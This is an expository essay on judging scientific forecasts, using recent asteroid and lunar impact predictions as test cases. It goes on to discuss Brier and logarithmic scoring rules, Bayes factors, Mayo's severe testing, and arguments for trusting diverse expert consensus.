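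According to the orbit, on 3 September 2016 the asteroid was somewhere in a strip of sky more than 2,100 arcseconds long, longer than the full Moon is wide, and a quarter of an arcsecond across. Deen and Lam searched images taken on four nights by a survey telescope at Palomar in California and found one faint signal that moved as the asteroid should have. They put the probability that chance would produce such a signal anywhere along the strip at about five in a billion. Images from two larger telescopes covered all the places where an asteroid on course for the Moon would have been, and showed nothing there.

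If the signal is 2024 YR4, the asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by 22,001 ± 49 km, assuming only gravity acts on it. Allowing for a Yarkovsky effect as large as any known for asteroids of similar size raises the uncertainty to as much as 522 km.

Deen and Lam's paper was online by 28 February 2026. Webb had taken its second set of images two days earlier, but the positions measured from them were not published until March. Deen and Lam therefore published their lunar miss distance before Webb's result was public, and could not have fitted it to Webb's. The two distances differ by 899 km, about 1.1 times Webb's standard deviation. A false signal at a random point on the strip would have agreed with Webb this closely only about 2% of the time. The match makes it considerably more likely that the 2016 signal was real, and it supports Webb's orbit with data from another telescope and another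 decade. Deen and Lam still call the signal a candidate. They expect the asteroid's return in 2028 to settle whether it is real, since their orbit predicts the asteroid's position in the sky then to within half an arcsecond.

### Asteroids that hit the Earth

Astronomers must wait another six years to see whether the forecast for 2032 was right, but for some much smaller asteroids they have had the answer within a day. *The fall of asteroid 2024 XA1 and the location of possible meteorites* (Gianotto, Carbognani and colleagues, 2025) lists the asteroids that were discovered before they hit the Earth. The first was 2008 TC3, which was three to four metres across. Richard Kowalski of the Mount Lemmon Survey in Arizona discovered it 20 hours before it came down over Sudan in October 2008, and searchers later recovered meteorites from it.

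Observers have measured the fall of 2023 CX1 more precisely. A Hungarian observatory found this asteroid, about 72 cm across, on the evening of 12 February 2023. Astronomers predicted that it would enter the atmosphere over Normandy less than seven hours later, and forecast the time to within a few seconds. The warning gave people in France and neighbouring countries time to set up cameras. In *Catastrophic disruption of asteroid 2023 CX1 and implications for planetary defense*, Egal, Vida and colleagues (2025) compared the orbit measured by telescopes with the fireball recorded by the cameras. At a height of about 102 km, the two were 90 metres apart.

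The team traced most of the difference to errors in the observatories' heights. Observers had confused height above sea level with height above the smooth ellipsoid that satellite navigation uses. After the team corrected the heights, the difference fell below 30 metres, and the calculated and observed times differed by three hundredths of a second. Strictly, the forecast's error should be counted as 90 metres, not 30, because the team made the correction after seeing the discrepancy. However, the heights really were wrong, and the team didn't adjust the orbit to match the fireball.

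Observers in Arizona discovered the asteroid 2024 XA1, about a metre across, at 05:54 UTC on 3 December 2024. The first four observations gave it less than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. Four more raised the chance to 100%, and at 07:50 the European Space Agency's automatic warning system issued an alert for an impact over eastern Siberia between 15:38 and 17:06. The predicted location was then uncertain by about 400 km. The last alert before impact came at 14:47, when 40 observations had narrowed the time to 16:14:53 ± 9 seconds and the location to a few kilometres. A later analysis of the data available at impact narrowed the location to about one kilometre.

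Gianotto and colleagues found a live webcam in the town of Lensk that pointed the right way, and saw the fireball appear at the predicted time. This was a less precise check than the cameras in France provided. But the team chose the webcam before the event using only the forecast, so they would have missed the fireball if the forecast had been badly wrong.

These successes come from a list that includes only asteroids that hit, so it cannot show whether astronomers ever declared an asteroid almost certain to hit when it later missed.

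### The rocket stage that hit the Moon

A piece of space junk provided a test with a much longer lead time. SpaceX launched two lunar landers in January 2025 and left the upper stage of the Falcon 9 rocket in a high orbit around the Earth. In September 2025 Bill Gray, who writes orbit software for astronomers, calculated that the stage would hit the Moon on 5 August 2026. Project Pluto's *Upper stage impacting the moon on 2026 August 5* (2026), Gray's page about the event, explains why he couldn't be sure at first. Sunlight pushes a hollow, tumbling rocket stage much harder than it pushes a rock of the same size, and the effect, which changes as the stage turns, adds up over months.

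With data up to 1 August, Gray forecast an impact at latitude 19.461° north and longitude 266.707° east. In theory the position was good to about 300 metres, but Gray said he would trust it only to a few kilometres because of the sunlight. NASA (2026) puts the centre of the new crater at 19.476° north and 266.714° east, about half a kilometre from Gray's point. The theoretical error bar was therefore too small, but Gray's wider estimate was sound.

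NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory made its own forecast, which was accurate to about 0.6 miles (1 km). The forecast's error region was an ellipse 2.1 miles long and 0.4 miles wide. The laboratory passed the location to the team running Danuri, a South Korean spacecraft in orbit around the Moon, and Danuri photographed the site within hours. The forecast time is harder to check. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Scientists are certain a wayward SpaceX rocket slammed into the moon* (2026), nobody saw the collision, although a telescope in Chile picked up what astronomers identified as the debris plume.

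Forecasters did less well on the size of the crater, which is about 18 metres wide. Fernando, Heldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Observational planning for the 2026 August 5 Falcon 9 Upper Stage*, had expected 20 to 30 metres. Anjum (2026), in *Assessment of the 5 August 2026 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Lunar Impact*, reports that another team had expected 40. Anjum also applied a standard formula for impact craters and got 46 to 57 metres, around three times the actual width. The formula assumes a compact body, but the stage was mostly empty tank. Anjum's preferred figure of 25 metres used no data from the new crater, but it doesn't count as a forecast because it was published after NASA's measurement.

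The best forecast was Gray's 17 metres. He based it on the crater left by a similar rocket stage that hit the Moon in 2022, so in this case a comparison with one earlier event did better than the general theory.

Fernando and colleagues could give only a range for the brightness of the impact flash, with the top more than 60,000 times the bottom. This was honest, but the range was so wide that almost no observation could have contradicted the forecast.

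### The 1997 XF11 announcement

Astronomers have also announced a possible impact that their data did not support. Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world. On 11 March 1998 he announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass about 46,000 km from the Earth's centre in October 2028. He called an approach within 0.002 astronomical units (300,000 km) "virtually certain" and told the press that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". The story made headlines around the world. A day later, astronomers reported that older observations had turned up and that the asteroid would pass about twenty times farther away.

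Chapman (1998) argues in *Case Study* that the new observations only provided an excuse to withdraw the warning. Within hours of the announcement, several researchers working independently had shown from the original data that the chance of an impact was essentially zero. Marsden had published without asking anyone outside his centre to check the calculation. Other researchers could not have checked it beforehand, because he held back the latest observations until his monthly publication.

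Chapman took part in the quarrel that followed, and he later replaced this draft of his account. Marsden said he wanted observers to look for the asteroid in new and old images, and they found older observations within a day. But in April he conceded that "virtually certain" had been an error and that the miss distance could be 10 to 15 times larger than he had announced.

The scares over 1997 XF11 and 2024 YR4 followed much the same course in the newspapers. But in 2025 the observations of 2024 YR4 did leave a 3% chance of impact, while the 1998 observations of 1997 XF11 never left more than a negligible chance. The 1998 error came from Marsden's misjudgment of the uncertainty, not from the laws of motion, and the procedure gave nobody else the opportunity to notice it.

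This case counts against Donis's view that people who can look at the record don't need scrutiny by other experts. In March 1998 astronomers had an excellent record of forecasting planetary motions, and a citizen who relied on it would have believed Marsden. Other experts found the error by repeating the calculation, thirty years before the event could have exposed it. For forecasts made decades ahead, that kind of check is often the only one available when people need it.

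### How far the record extends

By February 2026 astronomers had found eleven asteroids before they hit Earth, as Moscati, Fenucci and colleagues (2026) report in *From orbit to ground*. The median warning was about nine hours, and none was more than about six metres across. Nobody has forecast a dangerous impact decades ahead and then seen it happen.

Donis says astronomers can forecast the positions of asteroids years ahead to within tens of kilometres. The forecasts for the impacts of 2023 CX1 and 2024 XA1 can't confirm this because they covered only hours. The forecast for the rocket stage can't either, because it covered much less than a year and was off by about a kilometre. The 2032 forecast for 2024 YR4 is uncertain by hundreds of kilometres, even with Webb's observations. Orbits are known more precisely for asteroids that astronomers have tracked for decades, and Donis may be right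 about those. To test the claim, someone would have to compare a forecast published years before a close approach, with its error bars, to the asteroid's actual path.

A citizen who hears in 2026 that an asteroid will hit in 2050 therefore has to rely on the record of other kinds of forecast. There is good reason to think that this record applies to impacts too, because an impact is a close approach in which the distance is smaller than the Earth's radius. Gravity acts on the asteroid in the same way in both cases, and astronomers use the same calculation.

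The long lead time is a better reason for doubt. Astronomers can say definitely that an asteroid will hit only when nearly all of its possible paths hit the Earth. Even if the predicted path runs through the Earth's centre, the standard deviation of the predicted position must be about 2,000 km or less. The forecast for 2024 YR4 is already that precise almost seven years ahead, but errors grow every time an asteroid passes near a planet.

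*Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. III* (2026) gives an idea of how fast this happens. It compares future approaches calculated from best-fit orbits alone with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's list. For approaches up to 2035, the times differed by 36 minutes on average. Up to 2193, the laboratory's list confirmed only 59% of the approaches that the paper placed within the Moon's distance. Some of the orbits were very poorly known to begin with. Because the comparison is between two calculations, it shows how quickly forecasts can drift apart but not which of them is right.

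The citizen could learn before 2050 whether the orbit was sound. Whenever the asteroid came back into view, astronomers could compare its position with the predicted one, as they did for 2024 YR4 using the Webb telescope, and they would probably discover a wrong orbit years before the impact date. Because these checks would test the orbit on which the warning depended, they would be more direct evidence than astronomy's successes with other asteroids.

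Even if a forecast gets the time and place right, the damage remains uncertain. Most stony asteroids of this size begin to break up high in the atmosphere, under fairly low air pressure. 2023 CX1 held together until it was about 28 km above the ground, where it released 98% of its energy almost at once. Egal and colleagues found that almost no other recorded meteorite fall had behaved like this. For 2024 XA1, Gianotto and colleagues had to guess the strength of the rock, and their three guesses gave heights for the main break-up ranging from 24 to 41 km.

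Moscati and colleagues have since built a model that places meteorites from several past falls within 100 to 200 metres of where they landed. The researchers already knew those landing places, though, so the model still has to be tested on a future fall. The height at which an asteroid breaks up affects the damage on the ground. Egal and colleagues warn that an asteroid that bursts like 2023 CX1 does more damage, and they suggest that authorities plan to evacuate the area below when they expect such a burst.

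## Turning forecasts into a measure of evidence

Webb found 2024 YR4 half a standard deviation from its predicted place, and Gray's rocket stage hit the Moon half a kilometre from his forecast point. To measure how strongly such successes support the orbits behind the forecasts, statisticians grade each forecast with a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. They have shown that under one such rule, the total score is a measure of evidence.

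### The Brier score and honest forecasts

The oldest scoring rule still in common use comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a way to grade forecasters that they could not game, because he had noticed that it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the penalty is

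(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain pays 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The Brier score is the average penalty, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added an equal penalty for the "no rain" half of each forecast, which doubles all his figures.)

Brier's example used ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts scored 0.095 on the modern scale, while a constant forecast of a 30% chance of rain would have scored 0.21. Weather researchers often report the improvement as a skill score, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) does. Here the skill score is 1 − 0.095/0.21 = 0.55, so the forecasters' penalty was 55% lower than the constant forecast's.

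To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but announces p. The penalty she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the term q(1 − q), and the other term is smallest when p = q, so she does best to announce the probability she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if reporting your true belief always gives you a better expected score than reporting any other probability.

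Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the gap between p and y, without the square. A forecaster who believed there was a 30% chance of rain would have an expected penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p. She would minimize it by reporting p = 0, which means declaring rain impossible.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows how an improper rule can reward overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The typical error was 3.30 millibars, but the runs typically differed from one another by only 2.13, so anyone who took the spread of the runs as the uncertainty would have been overconfident. They then multiplied the spread by various factors and scored the results. The best factors under four proper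 rules were between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the forecasts. The best factor under an improper rule, which scored each forecast by the height of its probability curve at the outcome, was 0.05. That rule would have rewarded forecasters for reporting one-twentieth of a spread that was already too narrow.

### What calibration alone is worth

The Brier score shows how much a forecaster loses by repeating the long-run frequency of rain every day, which is calibrated but not sharp. Take a town with rain on 60 days out of 200, and three forecasters:

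- Constance forecasts 30% every day.
- Clara forecasts 90% on 50 days, with rain on 45 of them, and 10% on the other 150, with rain on 15.
- Oscar picks out the same days as Clara but forecasts 100% and 0%.

The Brier score splits into calibration and refinement. Calibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of rain on the days given that probability. Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes were among days given the same probability. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) notes that every proper score splits this way.

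| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constance | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| Clara | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Oscar | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −∞ |

Constance and Clara are equally well calibrated, but Constance's score is more than twice as bad because she cannot tell wet days from dry ones. To be well calibrated, she only had to look at the town's rainfall records.

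A forecaster whose ranges are narrower on average can score worse than another, even when both forecasters' ranges contain the outcome as often as they should. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a quantity that was much more variable at some times than at others, and compared methods of giving a range that should contain it 95% of the time. All the methods came close to 95%. But the method with the narrowest ranges on average gave ranges that shrank to a single point just when the quantity was most variable, so it scored worse than a method that followed the true uncertainty.

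A raw score also depends on how hard the forecasting problem is. In a desert where it rains on 5% of days, someone who forecasts 5% every day gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks better than Clara's 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn against comparing raw scores from different sets of cases. Skill scores help, since the desert forecaster's is 0 and Clara's is 0.57. They are slightly improper, but when there are many forecasts, a forecaster gains almost nothing by exploiting this.

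### The logarithmic score

The last column of the table gives the *logarithmic score*, or log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 if that probability was 1 and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The log score is also strictly proper.

Oscar's log score is minus infinity because it rained on days when he had said rain was impossible, but his Brier score is only slightly worse than Clara's. The Brier score is the more useful comparison for somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since Oscar's forecasts are nearly as good a guide as Clara's. But if his forecasts came from a theory that ruled out rain on those days, rain on any one of them would refute the theory.

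Another disputed feature of the log score is that it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, so a forecaster gets no credit for putting a high probability on a temperature one degree away. According to Gneiting and Raftery, atmospheric scientists have often preferred rules that give credit for being close.

### From scores to Bayes factors

The *Bayes factor* between two hypotheses is how many times more probable the observed data were under one than under the other. Multiplying the prior odds on a hypothesis by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing the data.

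Suppose a hypothesis H gives probabilities for a series of outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of the whole series is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | H) = P(x₁ | H) × P(x₂ | x₁, H) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, H).

Each factor is a forecast of the next outcome, made from H and the outcomes so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each term in the sum is the log score of one forecast. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂,

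ln(Bayes factor) = (total log score of H₁) − (total log score of H₂).

So a Bayes factor compares two predictive records. Clara's average log score beats Constance's by about 0.286 a day, or 57 over 200 days. If we treat the two forecasters' methods as rival hypotheses about the town's weather, the Bayes factor in Clara's favour is e⁵⁷, or more than 10²⁴ to 1.

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good traces the rule for updating odds to a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys. Alan Turing arrived at it independently in 1941 while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, where Good worked with him. Turing's team added up logarithms of Bayes factors in units called decibans, named after Banbury, the town where a printer made their stationery. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest change in evidence a person can notice. Gneiting and Raftery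 credit Good with pointing out in 1952 that the logarithm of the Bayes factor is a difference of log scores.

The statistician A. P. Dawid set out a general approach based on forecasting one step at a time in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). He called it *prequential*, from "predictive" and "sequential". A forecasting method uses the data so far to predict the next item and is scored when that item arrives. As Dawid explains in the summary of a later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, no observation is used to forecast itself, which removes one common source of misleadingly good results.

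Dawid also proposed that a judge should look only at the forecasts and the outcomes, and ignore where the forecasts came from. Under this principle, a forecaster's credentials and the number of colleagues who agree with her don't affect her score. This is close to Donis's advice to citizens.

The order of the outcomes need not affect the total score. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that when the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated measurements of one quantity, the log score is essentially the only rule whose total is the same in every order. Whether it matters when a theorist learned of a result is a separate question, which is part of the dispute over prediction and accommodation.

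### How strict the standard is

Suppose two astronomers forecast the same coordinate. Forecast A is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, in whatever unit suits the problem. Forecast B has the same centre and standard deviation 10. For a quantity that varies continuously, the height of each curve at the outcome takes the place of a probability. If the outcome is a distance x from the centre, the Bayes factor for A over B is

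10 × exp(−0.495x²).

A's curve is ten times as high as B's at the centre, which gives the 10, and it falls off much faster, which gives the exponential.

| Distance from centre | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 for A |
| 0.5 | 8.8 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 1.4 to 1 for A |
| 3 | 8.6 to 1 for B |
| 5 | about 24,000 to 1 for B |

A can gain at most a factor of 10 from one outcome, but there is no limit to what it can lose. An outcome 3 away from the centre cancels the gain from almost exactly one outcome 0.5 away, while an outcome 5 away cancels the gain from between four and five of them. A sharp forecast is risky in this sense, whereas B risks and gains little.

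Repeated success still builds strong evidence quickly. If ten outcomes in a row each fall 0.5 from the centre, and each was forecast before it was observed, the combined Bayes factor is 8.84¹⁰, or about 3 billion to 1 in favour of A. That is 95 decibans in Turing's units.

Turing also found a check on how often such numbers are misleading. Good illustrates it with a fair die and a loaded one that shows a six a third of the time. A six multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by 2, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average factor for "loaded" is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. When one hypothesis is true, the average factor in favour of its false rival is always 1, so large factors for the rival must be rare. The chance that the odds for the rival ever reach k to 1 is at most 1/k. If outcomes followed B, the chance of a run giving A odds of 3 billion to 1 would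 be at most 1 in 3 billion.

Webb's measurement of the asteroid 2024 YR4 in February 2026 fell 0.5 standard deviations from the forecast, if we treat the asteroid's position along the direction of uncertainty as a single coordinate. The measurement therefore favoured astronomers' stated error bar over one ten times as wide by about 8.8 to 1.

### Rivals that nobody entered

A Bayes factor compares only the hypotheses that somebody has put forward. In the run of ten outcomes, A beat B by 3 billion to 1, but A was probably wrong too. If its standard deviation of 1 were right, some of the ten outcomes should have fallen more than 0.5 from the centre. A forecast C with a standard deviation of 0.5 would have beaten A by 24 to 1.

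In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) gives a starker case, comparing the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. Seeing one white swan would be impossible if all swans were black, so the Bayes factor for the 90% hypothesis is infinite. But one white swan is hardly any evidence about whether the true figure is 90%, 50% or 30%.

A huge Bayes factor favoring astronomers' orbits over a weak rival would be equally unimpressive. A useful rival is one a competent critic might hold, such as the same orbit with error bars twice as wide or with a stronger push from sunlight.

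### Assumptions inside a hypothesis

Many hypotheses leave a quantity unspecified. The hypothesis that the points lie along a sloping line, for example, doesn't specify the slope, so it gives no forecast of the first outcomes until somebody says which slopes are plausible. Statisticians express that judgment as a *prior*, a probability curve over the possible slopes, and the Bayes factor depends on it.

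Fong and Holmes generated 100 data points from a line with slope 0.5, plus noise, and compared the hypotheses of a sloping line and a flat one. The data favoured the sloping line by 26 to 1 when the prior for the slope had a standard deviation of about 0.3, and by 13 to 1 when the standard deviation was 1. With a standard deviation of 100, the same data wrongly favoured the flat line by about 7 to 1.

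The wide prior allows for slopes hundreds of times steeper than the real one, even though it looks modest. The early forecasts were therefore extremely vague and scored very badly, and the good forecasts that came later did not make up the loss. Fong and Holmes suggest using some of the data to train each hypothesis and scoring only its forecasts of the rest. When they set aside a tenth of the data for training, the sloping line won under all three priors. Astronomers do something similar when they forecast from an orbit that months of observations have already narrowed down. Someone still has to choose how much data to use for training.

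### What a single outcome can show

A single yes-or-no forecast of a rare event provides very little evidence. Before Webb's observations, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. If it misses, the result will favor a rival who had called an impact impossible over the astronomers by only 1/0.96, or 1.04 to 1. Even against someone who had put the chance at 50%, it will favor the astronomers by less than 2 to 1.

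It would take many such cases to detect a serious fault. Suppose astronomers keep announcing 4% chances when the true frequency is 1%. Each asteroid that misses Earth favours the lower figure by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03 to 1, so it would take 98 misses in a row to reach 20 to 1. The forecast of an asteroid's position is a far better test of its calculated orbit, though newspapers tend to report only whether it will hit.

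### Severity: a rival account

Mayo rejects the Bayes factor as a complete account of evidence. In her view, what matters is whether the test could have exposed the claim's faults. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, state two conditions for a hypothesis H to pass a severe test:

1. The data agree with H.
2. If H were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with H less well.

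Their example is a student who gets a very high mark in a hard exam. The mark is good evidence that she has mastered the material if students who haven't mastered it almost never score so well. Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, and it requires no prior probabilities.

In Mayo's example, an inspector takes 100 readings of water temperature, each with a standard deviation of 10°F, so their average has a standard error of 1°F. The average is 152°F. If the true mean were 150°F, about 98% of such samples would have given a lower average, so the claim that the mean is above 150°F passes with severity 0.98. Severity is 0.84 for the claim that the mean is above 151°F, and only 0.16 for the claim that it is above 153°F.

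A Bayes factor comparing a mean of exactly 153°F with one of exactly 150°F favours 153°F by e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, because 153°F fits the data better. But taking this ratio as support for a mean of 153°F or more would be the mistake Mayo warns against.

If the asteroid 2024 YR4 had been on course for the Moon, it would have appeared well away from where Webb found it, so the claim that it was not on such a course passed a severe test. The same measurement was not a severe test of the claim that the old error bars were the right size. If they had been twice as wide as they should be, the chance of so close a match would have been 68% rather than 38%.

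Mayo's second condition is hard for outsiders to apply because it requires knowing what the test would have shown if the claim were false, and that usually takes an expert.

### Selective reporting

Both accounts fail if forecasters hide their misses. Suppose outcomes follow the wide forecast B, but a forecaster who favours A publishes only those that land within 1 of the centre, as about 8% will. After about 125 attempts she will have ten hits, and a reader who takes them for the whole record will calculate odds of about 2 billion to 1 for A, even though the full record would refute A many times over.

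A reader who knows how the forecaster chose which outcomes to publish can correct the Bayes factor for that selection, though she is unlikely to volunteer this information. Both hypotheses then imply that every *published* outcome will lie within 1 of the centre, so the only remaining evidence is where in that range it falls. A published hit at 0.5 favours A by 1.03 to 1 instead of 8.8 to 1.

Mayo doubts that supporters of Bayes factors take the problem seriously enough. Her example is a researcher whose drug trial fails and who then searches the data until some group of patients appears to have benefited. The data may be much more probable if the drug helps that group than if it does nothing. But the search would probably have turned up such a group even if the drug were useless, so the claim that the drug helps this group has not passed a severe test. Giving the claim a low prior probability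 would reduce the final odds, but Mayo replies that the fault lies in the method, which could hardly have failed to support the claim, and that the claim itself may be plausible.

*Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) applies the same reasoning to the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010. A pressure test is no evidence that a well is safe if the crew keep lowering the pressure until the well passes.

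The two sides disagree most sharply about when a researcher may stop collecting data. Someone who checks for a "significant" result after every measurement, and stops at the first one, is certain to find one eventually even if there is no effect. The Bayes factor for a given set of data is the same whether the researcher did this or fixed the number of measurements beforehand. Mayo considers this a defect of the Bayes factor. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who develops Bayesian tests, has replied that mathematical analysis refutes the feeling that such stopping is cheating.

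Turing showed that if both hypotheses are fully specified beforehand and one of them is true, the chance of the evidence ever favouring the wrong one by k to 1 is at most 1/k, however the researcher decides when to stop. Mayo accepts a limit of this kind but says it no longer holds if the researcher picks the rival hypothesis to fit the data. Forecasts published in advance meet the requirement to specify hypotheses beforehand, which is a strong practical reason to insist on them. However, all the published forecasts could be wrong, in which case the limit isn't guaranteed.

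Researchers try to prevent selective reporting by preregistration, which means publishing their plan before they collect the data. Rubin (2025) argues that this doesn't help anyone judge severity in Mayo's sense if researchers may depart from the plan, because nobody then knows how much the departures raised the rate of error. Forecasters need only publish every forecast before the outcome and leave it in place. The automatic alerts for small asteroids would be a good start, because a computer issues them before anyone knows whether they will come true. Someone would still have to keep a list of the alerts that came to nothing.

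## The case for relying on expert agreement

People who judge claims by expert agreement think that science is trustworthy because scientists find mistakes in each other's work. They take agreement as a sign that a claim has survived this criticism. In 1998, for example, other astronomers found the mistake in Brian Marsden's asteroid warning within hours.

### Criticism by a diverse community

The historian Naomi Oreskes defends relying on expert agreement in *Why Trust Science?* (2019). She argues that no single method marks good science. A geologist mapping rock layers, an epidemiologist comparing smokers with non-smokers and a physicist testing a prediction work in different ways, and each can follow the accepted method carefully and still be wrong. But they all have to submit their claims to other experts, who check them for faults during peer review, at conferences and in their own laboratories.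 Oreskes thinks this scrutiny works best when the critics differ, since people with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same assumptions.

One of her examples is a theory that Edward Clarke, an American physician, published in 1873. Clarke argued that because the body has a limited supply of energy, higher education would damage women's fertility. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women then practising medicine in the United States, challenged the theory with evidence she collected from women themselves.

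In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Solomon describes how Oreskes applies her view to climate change. Oreskes found that the people who publicly denied human-caused warming had not contributed to the peer-reviewed research on climate, although some had PhDs or university posts in other sciences. Solomon adds that this approach relies on experts being honest as well as knowledgeable. A drug company's researchers may know more than anyone else about its vaccine, but an outsider could still reasonably worry that they are biased.

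### Vickers's criterion

Oreskes does not think agreement makes a claim permanent. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers quotes her statement that "scientific truths are perishable" and disagrees. He finds it absurd to suppose that people in fifty years might say scientists used to believe smoking causes cancer.

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, the first chapter of his book on the subject, argues that anyone can identify claims that will last as long as science does. A claim qualifies if it meets two conditions:

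1. At least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact.
2. The relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse.

According to Vickers, scientists have never overturned a claim that met both conditions. He intends the conditions to be sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that does not meet them may still be true.

In an interview (Bacevic and Vickers, *When is a Fact a Fact?*), Vickers explains why he trusts a scientific community more than any of its members. When scientists debated whether atoms exist, some accepted the idea at once, while others were fiercely sceptical and took a long time to accept it. One scientist's opinion therefore reflects temperament as well as evidence. If nearly all scientists end up agreeing, the evidence must have been strong enough to convince even those inclined to resist it. Vickers calls 80% agreement weak, and he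 settled on 95% as the threshold because he doesn't expect scientists ever to reach 100%.

### Why Vickers does not rely on predictions

Vickers doubts that outsiders can judge how strongly a successful prediction supports a theory. As Alai explains in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, Vickers thinks that it is seldom clear whether a prediction was new and risky, and that working this out takes knowledge of several disciplines. Wrong theories can also make correct predictions, as when J. F. Meckel predicted gill slits in embryos from a mistaken theory of development.

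Another case in Vickers's book is *Tiktaalik*, a fossil fish with limb-like fins that palaeontologists found in the Canadian Arctic in 2004. They had searched rocks about 375 million years old because they expected such an animal there, and the discovery became a famous example of a successful prediction. But biologists had long accepted evolution on the evidence of anatomy, embryos, the distribution of species and, later, DNA. They would hardly have doubted evolution if the search had failed, and the discovery added little to their confidence.

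The prediction is also harder to judge than it looks. In 2010 another team reported footprints in Poland that seem to show four-legged animals walking at least ten million years before any known fish of *Tiktaalik*'s kind. An outsider would need a palaeontologist to explain how much this detracts from the prediction's success.

Many weak pieces of evidence can together outweigh a failed forecast. Suppose twenty independent lines of evidence each favour a claim by only 3 to 1. Together they favour it by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If a forecast then fails, and this counts against the claim by 1,000 to 1, the evidence still favours the claim by about 3.5 million to 1. Someone who had heard only about the failed forecast would reject a claim that specialists had good reason to keep. Physicists faced a similar conflict in 2011, when OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, contrary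 to the accumulated evidence for relativity.

Vickers thinks the evidence for most scientific claims is too large for any individual, even a scientist, to assess. He therefore calls agreement in a diverse community "the best proxy we can ever have" for assessing it all ourselves. Donis, by contrast, regards scrutiny as a proxy for the predictive record. Vickers's argument is stronger than Donis's when applied to a claim like human evolution, which rests on many kinds of evidence. It is weaker for asteroid orbits, where a single kind of forecast tests the theory directly and outsiders can see the results.

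### When agreement is evidence

Experts can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), argues that outsiders should trust a consensus when the experts' knowledge is the best explanation of it. The alternatives include luck, pressure and a practical need to present a united front. He proposes three conditions:

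- **Social calibration:** the experts share basic assumptions, standards of evidence and terminology, so they are really agreeing about the same thing.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** the consensus seems to rest on several different kinds of evidence.
- **Social diversity:** people with different backgrounds and interests share the consensus.

The consensus that smoking causes cancer does well on all three. Researchers using patient records, animal experiments and the chemistry of tobacco smoke reached the same conclusion, and scientists with very different interests accept it.

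Goldman's point that an expert who merely copies another adds no evidence matters even more in a larger group. Suppose ten judges each give the right answer 60% of the time, whether a claim is true or false. One judge's "yes" favours the claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. If all ten say yes independently, their answers favour it by

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1.

If nine of them copied the tenth, the figure is still 1.5 to 1.

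An outsider usually doesn't know which of these happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the judges all copied one source and a 90% chance that they answered independently. Then

P(all say yes, if the claim is true) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.0654

P(all say yes, if the claim is false) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0401.

The ratio is only 1.6 to 1. Ten independent judges of this quality would all say yes to a true claim only about once in 165 times, so when they do all say yes, copying is the more likely explanation. Even if each judge is right 90% of the time, a 10% chance of copying reduces the ratio to 40 to 1, from about 3.5 billion to 1.

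Copying here stands for anything that could mislead all the judges at once, such as a faulty instrument or an assumption nobody has questioned. Once a few dozen competent experts agree, thousands more add little unless they would be likely to notice an error the others missed. Vickers's criterion therefore depends heavily on its diversity condition.

### Why some dissent can strengthen agreement

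If nine of the ten judges say yes and one says no, they can't have copied, assuming that judges who copy always give the same answer. Their answers favour the claim by 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, compared with 1.6 to 1 when all ten say yes. Unanimity would be stronger evidence than this split only if the chance of copying were below about 1 in 2,900.

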